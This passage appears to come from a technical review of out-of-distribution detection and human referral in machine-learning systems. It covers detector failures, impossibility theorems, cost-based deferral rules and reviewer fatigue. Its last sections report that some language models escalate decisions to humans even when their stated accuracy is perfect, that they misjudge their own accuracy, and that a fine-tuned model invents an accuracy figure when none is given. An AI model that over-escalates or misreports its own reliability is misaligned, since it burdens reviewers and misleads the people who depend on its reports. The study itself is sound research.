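Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, although each has only one official label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify these images, then tested how well detection scores separated them from the unfamiliar images in ImageNet-OOD. The AUROC was only about 0.6. The images with several labels come from the same source as the rest of ImageNet, so a detector should not flag them.

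The opposite error, passing unfamiliar inputs as familiar, is at least as common. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, then showed it pictures of dogs. It labelled many of them as trucks, with the same confidence as real trucks. Networks trained on ImageNet were so confident about close-up pictures of stripes that every logit-based score did about as well as guessing. Across 14 networks and three collections of unfamiliar images, softmax confidence had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and energy and two similar scores were also above 60%. Larger networks did better, but even the largest version of DINOv2 passed 56% of ImageNet-OOD images as familiar using softmax confidence.

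The same happens with text. Li and colleagues tested a language classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96% accurate on familiar pairs of sentences. Thresholds set to accept 95% of those pairs also accepted 95% to 96% of pairs based on image captions, which is no better than chance. For a dataset of questions and sentences from Wikipedia, the paper's text reports that more than 92% were accepted, but its detailed results give 83% to 88%. Accepting the caption pairs may do little harm, since the same three answers apply to them, but the Wikipedia dataset is for a different task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question.

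Krumpl and colleagues measured the confusion by splitting familiar images into those the network classified correctly and those it misclassified. The table gives average AUROCs for softmax confidence, for nearest-neighbour distance, and for GRAM, which compares patterns of activity in many layers with those seen in training.

| Score | Unfamiliar vs correctly classified | Unfamiliar vs misclassified | Misclassified vs correctly classified |
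|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

Softmax confidence is the best of the three at finding errors on familiar images, which also makes it the worst at telling those errors from novel images. GRAM detects novelty equally well in both groups but is useless for finding errors.

Energy scores can also confuse difficult images with unfamiliar ones. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) studied classifiers trained on partly mislabelled data. Low-confidence errors made up 93% of their mistakes on familiar images, and the energies of these images overlapped with those of unfamiliar ones. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) uses energy to separate easy images from hard ones, which means that high energy can indicate difficulty as well as novelty.

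### Which cases reach a person

Suppose a hospital's network reads 1,000 chest X-rays. Fifty are of familiar kinds but fit two diagnoses about equally well, and ten show diseases absent from the network's training data. The network's confidence is below 90% for all fifty ambiguous X-rays and four of the novel ones, but it labels the other six novel ones as pneumonia with 99% confidence. If the hospital refers every X-ray below 90% confidence to a radiologist, it will refer at least 54, only four of them novel. To catch the other six, it would have to raise the threshold above 99%, which would also refer every familiar X-ray with a confidence of 99% or less.

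The fifty ambiguous referrals may still be useful, because the network is likely to make mistakes on them and a radiologist may do better. Softmax confidence is a reasonable trigger if the aim is only to reduce errors on familiar kinds of X-ray. But the six X-rays it does not refer are the ones a hospital would want a novelty detector to catch. The radiologist also can't tell from the score whether a referred X-ray is ambiguous and requires a choice between the network's top diagnoses, or is novel and requires a diagnosis that is not on the network's list.

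Some detectors combine scores that fail in different ways. Li and colleagues added softmax confidence to the Mahalanobis distance, which helped some networks detect textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Gursoy and Mansard combine energy with measures of how easily a small change in the features would alter the decision and how much the probabilities change when the image is flipped or cropped. On images altered to fool the classifier, their combined score had a higher average AUROC than any of 15 existing detectors on all four networks they tested. However, all three measures come from one classifier, so they cannot detect a difference that its features leave out.

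### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

Ensembles offer a way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers train several networks on the same data and compare their answers. Bayesian methods do something similar with a probability distribution over a network's parameters. The uncertainty of the averaged prediction then splits into two parts:

$\mathcal{H}\left(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\right) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\mathcal{H}(p(y \mid x, \theta))\right] + \mathcal{I}(y; \theta)$.

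Here $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, $\theta$ is the parameters of one network, and the average is over networks. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, called aleatoric, and the second, called epistemic, is how much they disagree. If two networks both give cat and dog 50% each, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives cat 100% and the other gives dog 100%, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic. An ambiguous image should produce the first pattern and an unfamiliar one the second, so disagreement looks like a better novelty score than confidence.

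Li and colleagues object that disagreement also depends on how much familiar data the networks were trained on. With more data, fewer parameter settings remain plausible, and in the limit only one is left. The epistemic term is then zero for every input, including unfamiliar ones. They demonstrated this with a Bayesian last layer that classified images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks using features from a network trained on ImageNet. As the training data grew, the range of plausible parameters shrank and detection got worse, until it was close to that of a single ordinary classifier.

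This experiment varied only the last layer, so all the plausible classifiers shared the same features. Large networks trained from different starting points can agree on familiar images and still disagree elsewhere, so full ensembles may hold up better. An ensemble was the best detector in the liver-scan study described earlier, where it caught all 13 failed outlines. But that study tested error detection, and networks that have all learned the same shortcut will agree on a novel image that fits it.

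### Training on sample outliers

Outlier exposure tries to make the classifier unsure about anything unfamiliar, and so to bring the two kinds of uncertainty together. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that they stay mixed even if the training succeeds perfectly. The ideal classifier gives class $k$ the probability

$p(\text{familiar} \mid x)\, p(k \mid x, \text{familiar}) + \frac{1}{K}\left(1 - p(\text{familiar} \mid x)\right)$.

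Softmax confidence can rate a certainly familiar image as more novel than one that may be an outlier. With ten classes, an image that is certainly familiar but fits two classes equally well has a highest probability of 50%. A second image has a 50% chance of being an outlier but would clearly belong to one class if it were familiar, so its highest probability is 55%. The energy margin avoids this problem in theory, but in Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments the methods performed about equally well when trained in the same way.

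Outlier exposure has a larger drawback under covariate shift, when images look different but their correct labels stay the same. Li and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 normally and another with outlier exposure, using images from Tiny ImageNet as outliers. The second was better at detecting most collections with new classes, though not handwritten digits. But its accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower on familiar kinds of object when the images came from other collections or had added blur, fog or similar distortions. It was also significantly less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Liu and colleagues, who used outlier exposure only for a short fine-tuning, had found a much smaller loss, with the error rate on CIFAR-10 rising from 5.16% to 5.32%. A system trained with outlier exposure could refer more cases and make more mistakes on those it keeps.

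A model should learn to handle some covariate shifts but not others. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out that some artefacts make an image unusable for the task, and that the artefacts in its tests greatly reduced classifiers' accuracy. Referring such images to a human is appropriate even though the correct label has not changed. However, outlier exposure makes a network less accurate under mild shifts as well.

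The choice of outliers also matters. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) found that outlier exposure worked very well on small images, where the sample outliers closely resembled the test outliers. For larger images, the sample outliers were less similar to the test outliers.

Engineers can instead add an extra class for "anything else", so that the classifier at least has an option for inputs that fit none of its other labels. Li and colleagues tried this with a network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class because they resemble cups, but it did not reliably do the same with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups or skyscrapers.

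## What every detector has to assume about the unfamiliar

Even detectors trained without sample outliers depend on assumptions about what unfamiliar inputs are like. Zhang and colleagues proved that no detector can avoid this.

### A blind spot for every score

Their theorem covers detectors that score one input at a time, even those with perfect knowledge of the familiar distribution. It assumes only that different familiar inputs sometimes get the same score, which is hard to avoid when a detector reduces thousands of pixel values to one number. Every such detector fails to distinguish some unfamiliar sources from the familiar one. At every threshold, it flags the same share of inputs from these sources as from the familiar one, so its AUROC is 0.5.

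The proof builds such a source from the detector's own scores. It groups the familiar inputs by score. Within some groups, it makes certain inputs rarer and others more common, without changing how often each group comes up. The result is a different source with exactly the same distribution of scores. For example, suppose the familiar source produces images A, B, C and D equally often, and the detector scores A and B at 10 and C and D at 20. A source that produces only A and C, equally often, also gets a score of 10 half the time and 20 half the time.

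Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with points from a standard Gaussian in two dimensions. A perfect density model ranks these points by their distance from the centre. If we move every point onto the diagonal line $x_1 = x_2$ without changing its distance from the centre, (3, 4) becomes roughly (3.5, 3.5). The detector cannot distinguish the new points from familiar ones, though anyone who plotted fifty of them would see the line at once. A typicality test fails too, because it uses only the density.

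The same detector can succeed on one unfamiliar source and do worse than chance on another. When a tight cluster of unfamiliar points, with a standard deviation of 0.1, is centred at (3, 3), it lies further out than almost all familiar points, and the AUROC is above 0.99. When the same cluster is centred at (0, 0), the AUROC is 0.01. A score that instead rises as points get closer to the diagonal would detect the points on the line perfectly, but its AUROC would be close to 0 for a cluster around (3, −3).

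The theorem does not show how common a detector's undetectable sources are, or whether any of them matter in practice. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers have to specify which unfamiliar sources they want to detect before they can usefully compare detectors.

### What more data can teach

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when detection is learnable, meaning that some algorithm gets ever closer to the best available detector as its training set grows, whichever of the allowed pairs of familiar and unfamiliar sources it faces. Ordinary classification can be learnable for every possible source because the training examples come from the same source as the test inputs. In OOD detection, all the training examples are familiar, but the test inputs may not be.

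Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable if the familiar and unfamiliar sources can be any pair, because the two may overlap. Suppose the familiar source produces images A and B equally often, and the unfamiliar source produces B and C equally often. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, an image B is familiar nine times out of ten, and the best detector accepts it. If 90% are unfamiliar, the best detector flags it. The training data contain only A and B in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which detector is better. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) adapts the theory to the usual evaluation measures and again proves several impossibility theorems.

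Detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens an earlier result by Fang and colleagues to show that this holds however complex the detector is. Infinitely many pairs of familiar and unfamiliar sources fit any finite set of familiar examples, and a detector cautious enough for all of them would also have to flag many familiar inputs. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, no algorithm can keep its expected error rate below 9% on every pair of sources, compared with 10% for accepting every input.

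Garov and Chaudhuri then worked out which further conditions make detection learnable. In the table, the two sources never overlap.

| Added condition | Learnable? | Is there a fixed number of examples that is always enough? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates the sources | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| The density of one source changes gradually, within a known limit | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
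| The familiar region is convex (it has no holes or dents) | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The familiar region is convex and the familiar source has a density, so its edge carries no probability | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

If the gap is known, the detector can accept every input whose distance from a training example is less than the gap. If the training inputs are 3, 4 and 9 and the gap is 2, it accepts everything between 1 and 6 and between 7 and 11. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it flags fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate. This is the nearest-neighbour detector with $k = 1$ and the gap as its threshold. But engineers cannot learn the size of the gap from familiar examples, so they have to assume it. They also have to assume that the gap exists in the features they use, which was not true of the network that gave dogs and cats almost the same features.

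Fang and colleagues also show that, for detectors built from fully connected networks, non-overlapping sources are learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the result offers little practical help. They are more optimistic about images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style, but advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

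### The ugly duckling theorem

Describing a gap between sources requires a way to measure how similar two inputs are. The physicist Satosi Watanabe showed in *Knowing and Guessing* (1969) that such a measure requires a choice of which features count. According to his ugly duckling theorem, every pair of distinct things is equally similar if all possible predicates count equally, so an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

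An example with three images shows why. A predicate can be true or false of each image, which gives eight possible patterns.

| Predicate | Pneumonia X-ray | Clear chest X-ray | Foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is one of these three images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shows a chest | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shows pneumonia or a foot | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does not show pneumonia | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shows pneumonia | Yes | No | No |
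| Shows a clear chest | No | Yes | No |
| Shows a foot | No | No | Yes |
| Is none of these three images | No | No | No |

The two chest X-rays agree on four of the eight predicates, but each of them also agrees with the foot on four. More generally, with $n$ distinct objects there are $2^n$ patterns, and any two objects agree on half of them.

Counting predicates gives no reason to prefer "shows a chest" to "shows pneumonia or a foot", even though the second looks contrived. Suppose "shows a chest" counts ten times as much as any other predicate. The two chest X-rays now agree on 13 points out of 17, and each agrees with the foot on only 4, so the foot is the odd one out. If "shows pneumonia" counts ten times as much instead, the clear X-ray and the foot agree on 13 points, and the pneumonia X-ray is the odd one out.

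In practice, nobody counts all predicates equally. A detector built on a classifier's features gives most weight to whatever separates the classifier's labels.

### Rankings that change with the test

Benchmarks show how much a detector's results depend on the unfamiliar images that researchers choose. Early studies often tuned and tested detectors on the same unfamiliar collection. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) used three collections instead: a familiar one, an unfamiliar one for setting the threshold, and a different unfamiliar one for testing. They also trained a classifier to separate the first two collections. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on those two, but when the third replaced the second, it averaged 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

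Shafaei and colleagues found that all the methods they tested did much worse on larger, more realistic images than on simple ones such as digits. Some did little better than guessing, and even the best averaged below 80% accuracy. The largest of these images measured only 96 by 96 pixels, and detectors have improved considerably since.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods under common rules and found no single best method. The table gives the AUROC of six methods with CIFAR-10 and with ImageNet as the familiar data. ASH removes the weakest activations in a late network layer before computing the score.

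| Method | CIFAR-10, near OOD | CIFAR-10, far OOD | ImageNet, near OOD | ImageNet, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

ASH is the worst of the six on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet. The ranking can also change when only the unfamiliar images change. On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour method scores higher than softmax confidence on far OOD images but lower on near ones. The highest near-OOD score on ImageNet was 0.82, which ASH reached on a network trained with more varied versions of its images. However, the researchers sorted the ImageNet collections into near and far by how difficult they were for detectors, which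 partly explains why the near scores are low.

Outlier exposure had the best near-OOD score on CIFAR-100, at 0.88, because its sample outliers resembled one of the test collections. On far-OOD images it scored 0.81, behind several methods that used no outliers.

Results also depend on what researchers count as familiar, because many detectors flag a change of style as readily as a new kind of object. OpenOOD includes a stricter test in which blurred, restyled or newly collected photographs of the known classes count as familiar. On ImageNet, this test lowered the AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.76 to 0.61 for near OOD images and from 0.85 to 0.72 for far ones.

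Newer methods have not settled which detector is best. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors on seventeen collections of familiar images, using networks such as CLIP, which compare images with class names. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, each detector also accepted more than 80% of unfamiliar ones (FPR@95) on at least one collection. Changing only the network changed which detector performed best in 7 of 13 comparisons.

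They trace the reversals to two signals: how strongly an image matches its best class name, and how far that match stands out from the rest. Softmax confidence uses only the second. This works well on ImageNet, but on a collection of bird photographs it passed 23% of unfamiliar images as familiar, compared with 2% for the highest logit.

One of the seven detectors, NegLabel, also compares images with a list of names for things outside the familiar classes. Relative to softmax confidence, it lowered FPR@95 by 13.1 percentage points on ImageNet but raised it by 38.4 points on handwritten digits. NegLabel selected nearly the same words both times, but they described the unfamiliar images much better for ImageNet.

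De la Jara and colleagues' remedy is to flag an image if its original score or either of the two signals looks unusual. On their main tests, this cut the average FPR@95 of softmax confidence from 42.6% to 30.5%. Combining signals makes a detector less dependent on any one assumption, but nearly a third of unfamiliar images still passed in these tests.

### Ordinary novelty and worst cases

The impossibility theorems allow for unfamiliar sources constructed to produce the inputs a detector misses. Real novelty is usually not adversarial, since new diseases and scanners do not change in response to a detector's scores. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have properties that make detection easier and that the general theory does not assume.

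Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They measured how sharply a network's loss curves as its parameters change. Although the theorems don't guarantee it, the average curvature was higher for unfamiliar images with all four familiar collections. On ImageNet, it was about 26,800 for familiar images, 46,500 for near OOD images and 61,300 for far ones. A detector based on this difference improved the average AUROC by 1.63% over earlier methods.

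However, natural images that nobody designed to defeat a detector can also fall into its blind spot. Glow gave images of house numbers higher likelihoods than the photographs it was trained on, probably because of estimation error. De la Jara and colleagues' detectors also failed on collections of ordinary images.

Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, looked for plausible images that detectors fail to flag. They trained an image generator on house numbers and searched its output for the images that each detector scored as most familiar. Six detectors trained with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data had an AUROC above 0.99 on ordinary house numbers. On the images from the search, their AUROCs ranged from 0.17 for a Mahalanobis detector to 0.89 for one that combines several measures. Detectors with almost identical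 benchmark scores can therefore differ greatly in how easily a plausible image gets past them, though the study does not show how often such images would turn up by chance.

The reply based on ordinary novelty is therefore strongest when new inputs resemble those the detector has already handled well. De la Jara and colleagues recommend retesting a detector whenever the familiar data or the underlying network changes, and reporting its worst result as well as its average. The reply does not apply when people have a reason to get unusual inputs past the detector, because they can keep altering an input until its score falls below the threshold.

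## Turning a novelty score into a decision to refer

The threshold on a novelty score determines which cases go to a person, and the best place for it depends on what referrals and mistakes cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for this. Referring a case costs $c_l$, mostly the reviewer's time, and a wrong action costs a larger amount, $c_w$. A correct action costs nothing. If the system has a probability $p$ of being right, acting costs $(1-p)\,c_w$ on average, so it should refer the case when

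$c_l < (1-p)\,c_w$, which is the same as $p < 1 - \dfrac{c_l}{c_w}$.

When mistakes cost four times as much as referrals, the system should refer whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. Suppose a referral costs £5 and a mistake £20. Acting without a referral costs £2 on average if the system is 90% likely to be right, and £8 if it is 60% likely. At 75%, acting costs £5 on average, the same as a referral.

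A system that misjudges its chance of being right applies the wrong threshold. If it overestimates that chance by 10 percentage points, it acts whenever the true chance is above 65%, instead of 75%. At a true chance of 70%, acting costs £6 on average, while a referral costs £5. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost grows with the size of the bias in either direction.

The rule also assumes that the person is always right. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version that compares the model's expected loss with the person's. If the person is right with probability $q$, the expected loss from a referral is $c_l + (1-q)\,c_w$, and the system should refer only when $p < q - c_l/c_w$. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, the threshold in the example falls from 75% to 65%.

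### From a score to a chance of being right

A novelty score does not give $p$. To apply the cost rule, engineers have to know how often the model is right on inputs with a given score $s$, which depends on where those inputs come from:

$P(\text{right} \mid s) = P(\text{familiar} \mid s)\, a_{\text{fam}} + P(\text{OOD} \mid s)\, a_{\text{OOD}}$,

where $a_{\text{fam}}$ and $a_{\text{OOD}}$ are the model's accuracy on familiar and OOD inputs with that score.

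The same novelty score can lead to different decisions, depending on how common OOD cases are and how often the model is right on them. Suppose a score is 40 times as common among OOD X-rays as among familiar ones, and the model is right on 95% of the familiar ones. If 1% of all X-rays are OOD, an X-ray with this score has a 29% chance of being OOD. If the OOD X-rays show diseases the model cannot name, it gets all of them wrong, so its overall chance of being right is 68% and the system should refer the case. If the OOD X-rays instead come from a new scanner and the model is right on 90% of them, its chance of being right is 94% and the system should act. The system should also act if X-rays showing the unfamiliar diseases make up only 0.1% of the total, because the model's chance of being right is then 91%.

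Training data contain none of the OOD quantities. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) makes this point about the share of OOD inputs, which it describes as outside the practitioner's control and probably not well known. Hodge and colleagues criticise studies that equate "unfamiliar" with "unsafe" and treat a detector's recall or accuracy as a measure of safety. An autonomous system can handle some unfamiliar situations safely, though its designers cannot guarantee this in advance.

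### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

Most systems should refer both familiar inputs that they are likely to get wrong and OOD inputs. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for doing both. The system should refer an input when

$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\left(1 - \max_k p(k \mid x)\right) + c_{\text{out}}\, R(x) > c_{\text{in}}$.

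The first term reflects the chance of a mistake if the input is familiar. The second contains $R(x)$, the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar density. The constant $c_{\text{in}}$ is the weight on referring a familiar input, and $c_{\text{out}}$ is the weight on accepting an OOD one. Both constants also depend on the share of OOD inputs and on how many referrals the reviewers can take. The table applies the rule with $c_{\text{in}} = 0.1$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 0.4$.

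| Highest class probability | $R(x)$ | First term | Second term | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.200 | 0.205 | Refer |
| 75% | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.004 | 0.129 | Refer |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.070 | Act |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.110 | Refer |

The last input is neither very ambiguous nor very unfamiliar, but the two terms together exceed 0.1.

Narasimhan and colleagues also show that relying on confidence alone can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions. Suppose a classifier is trained on only two diseases, and a third is new. One X-ray has a 49.5% chance of showing each known disease and a 1% chance of showing the new one. Another has a 5% chance for each known disease and a 90% chance for the new one. The classifier assigns each known disease a 50% chance on both X-rays, so no confidence threshold can refer the second X-ray without also referring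 the first.

The rule requires the density of unfamiliar inputs, which engineers do not have. As substitutes, Narasimhan and colleagues propose either combining existing confidence and novelty scores or estimating the missing quantities from a mixed sample of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

A simpler approach sets a separate threshold for each score and accepts an answer only if it passes both. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, found that two scores worked better than one, with clear gains on far OOD images but little gain on near ones. Two thresholds can never do worse than one on their measure, because setting one to accept everything leaves a single score. But the measure uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test images, and engineers have to choose theirs before they see the unfamiliar inputs.

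### When novel cases are rare

Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day, 100 of them on novel cases. A detector with a 1% false positive rate and 45% recall would flag 45 of the novel cases and 9,999 of the 999,900 familiar ones. Reviewers would get 10,044 referrals, of which about one in 223 is novel, and the other 55 novel cases would go through without review. The recall figure comes from work on monitoring language models.

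At two minutes each, the referrals take 335 hours, or a full eight-hour day for each of 42 reviewers. Each reviewer sees 240 cases a day, of which one, on average, is novel. Better recall would hardly change this, because a detector that caught all 100 novel cases would still refer about 100 familiar cases for every novel one. For half the referrals to be novel at the original recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.0045%.

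If the model gets every novel case wrong and reviewers get every one right, the referrals prevent 45 mistakes. Under the cost rule, they are worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than 223 times as much as a referral. If the model would also have been wrong on 5% of the familiar cases it refers, reviewers can correct another 500 mistakes, and the break-even ratio drops to about 18. Most of the benefit then comes from correcting ordinary errors, which a confidence score might find at lower cost.

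The detector is also hard to check because novel cases are rare. A random audit of 10,000 decisions would contain one novel case on average, far too few to estimate recall.

### Effects on reviewers

People who search for something rare tend to miss it. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and the effect is hard to reduce. If reviewers missed 30% of the novel cases they received, the system in the example would correctly handle only about 31 of each day's 100. This estimate is rough because novel cases are even rarer in the example, and a reviewer who has to recognise an unforeseen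 problem is not searching for a known target.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that rarity mainly changes how much evidence people demand before they report a target, not how well they can distinguish targets from other things. Feedback seems to contribute, because when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, and people become more reluctant to report anything. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead widen the rare category to include more ordinary cases. Reviewers who never learn how their cases turned out might therefore start to judge ordinary cases as novel. One remedy that has worked in experiments is to insert short blocks with many targets and give feedback only on those.

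Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. They studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. If they are right, shorter review sessions may help more than extra practice targets.

Frequent false alarms also cause alarm fatigue, which *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* describes as a loss of sensitivity that leads staff to respond late, inadequately or not at all. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm for 461 intensive-care patients. They recorded 2,558,760 alarms, and 88.8% of the 12,671 arrhythmia alarms that nurse scientists checked were false, as Kaski, Vanhatalo and colleagues (2015) report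 in *False arrhythmia alarms can be reduced by algorithm improvements*. In the example above, more than 99% of referrals would be for inputs that were not novel.

### Training the referral decision

A novelty detector has no information about the person who receives the case. Learned deferral trains the system to decide when that person is likely to do better. Engineers collect cases with both the correct answer and the person's answer, and give the classifier one extra output, "defer". For each case, training raises the output for the correct class, and also raises "defer" if the person was right. With enough data, the system should refer an input when

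$P(\text{person right} \mid x) \ge \max_k p(k \mid x)$.

Such a system can decide an unusual case itself when the person would also get it wrong, or refer a common one that the person handles especially well. But it learns this comparison from its training cases and may get it wrong on inputs unlike them.

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) tested this on glaucoma screening in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, using 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed the disease. They compared two learned-deferral methods with five methods that refer images above an uncertainty threshold. They trained the learned-deferral methods with a fixed penalty for each referral instead of a particular doctor's answers. If a method refers the right images, accuracy on the rest should rise as it refers more.

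On ordinary test images, both learned methods improved accuracy at first, but performance declined once one had referred about 15% of images and the other about 40%. One method had learned a shortcut and mostly referred images that showed glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly.

When the researchers added blur or noise to the images, the learned methods became unreliable. With one, lowering the penalty for referring sometimes led to fewer referrals. The other consistently referred noisy images it would have classified correctly and kept ones it got wrong. The best uncertainty method, a Bayesian one called SWAG, still referred the right images with both blur and noise. But another uncertainty method reduced accuracy even on ordinary images, and small changes to a threshold sometimes caused a method to refer everything.

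Wundram and Baumgartner also tested the models on photographs from a camera absent from the training data. None of the models classified these acceptably, so the researchers did not test deferral on them. In a clinic, however, a referral trigger matters most in this situation, because the system should refer nearly every image. The study covers only two learned methods and one collection, so it does not show that learned deferral always fails this way.

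Learned deferral also usually assumes that a person's accuracy stays the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's system considers the time and whether the person's recent answers were right, and refers fewer cases to them when their accuracy drops. On chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist whose accuracy varied over the week, it raised the average AUROC for the findings from 0.792 to 0.837. On the recorded answers of three people who had labelled photographs, it raised accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last gain could have been due to chance.

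A referral can make the reviewer less accurate on later cases. Referring an easy case early in the day, for example, may leave the reviewer less attentive to a harder one later. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates reviewers who improve as they warm up and then tire with each case they receive. Its system learns which cases to refer within a minimum and maximum workload, and was more accurate than earlier methods that ignore fatigue.

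Neither approach solves the problem of novel inputs. A system that detects that its reviewer is tiring will keep more cases, including unfamiliar ones on which its confidence may be misplaced. Mou and colleagues warn that this can weaken human oversight and say that experts should be able to override the system. They add that a system that rarely refers cases cannot detect when the reviewer has recovered, because it receives the reviewer's results only on the cases it refers.

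### When a language model decides for itself

A language model can also make the referral decision without a separate detector. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on four kinds of decision: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. They also tested moral dilemmas as a separate check. Each model first made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human.

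Each case came with the accuracy of a simple rule for cases of that kind, for instance that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. The researchers compared cases with different stated accuracies to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. They call this the model's implicit threshold.

The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. According to their fitted lines, the latter two would escalate more than half the time even at perfect accuracy. Under the cost rule, a threshold of 53% is right if a mistake costs about twice as much as a referral, and GPT-5-nano's 91% is right if it costs about 11 times as much. No ratio of costs justifies a threshold over 100%. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted its threshold. Newer models have replaced some of these, so the individual figures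 matter less than how widely they vary.

The models also misjudged their own accuracy. Without the accuracy statements, their escalation rates implied that they put their accuracy at 76% to 97% on average, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. A model could be overconfident and still escalate often, as Mixtral 8x7B did.

The researchers then told two models that a mistake was four times as bad as escalating, and counted how often the models made the choice that the 75% threshold requires.

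| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the statement, calculating the expected cost of a mistake and comparing it with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice almost every time at cost ratios from 2 to 50, including on the film decisions, which were not in its training examples.

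When the researchers removed the accuracy statement, the fine-tuned model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the rest of the calculation correctly. It was right about 84% of the time overall, but only 48% to 68% of the time when mistakes were penalized four times as heavily as escalating. Fine-tuning had taught it to weigh mistakes against escalation, but not to estimate its own chance of being right. For a truly novel case, there is no record of similar cases from which to calculate accuracy.

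### Handing over the case

If a system scores ambiguity and novelty separately, it can show the reviewer why a case was referred and send different information with each kind. Evidence for each of the model's leading answers is useful when a case is ambiguous, but for a novel case the reviewer needs the original input, an indication of what looks unfamiliar and a way to enter an answer that the model does not offer.

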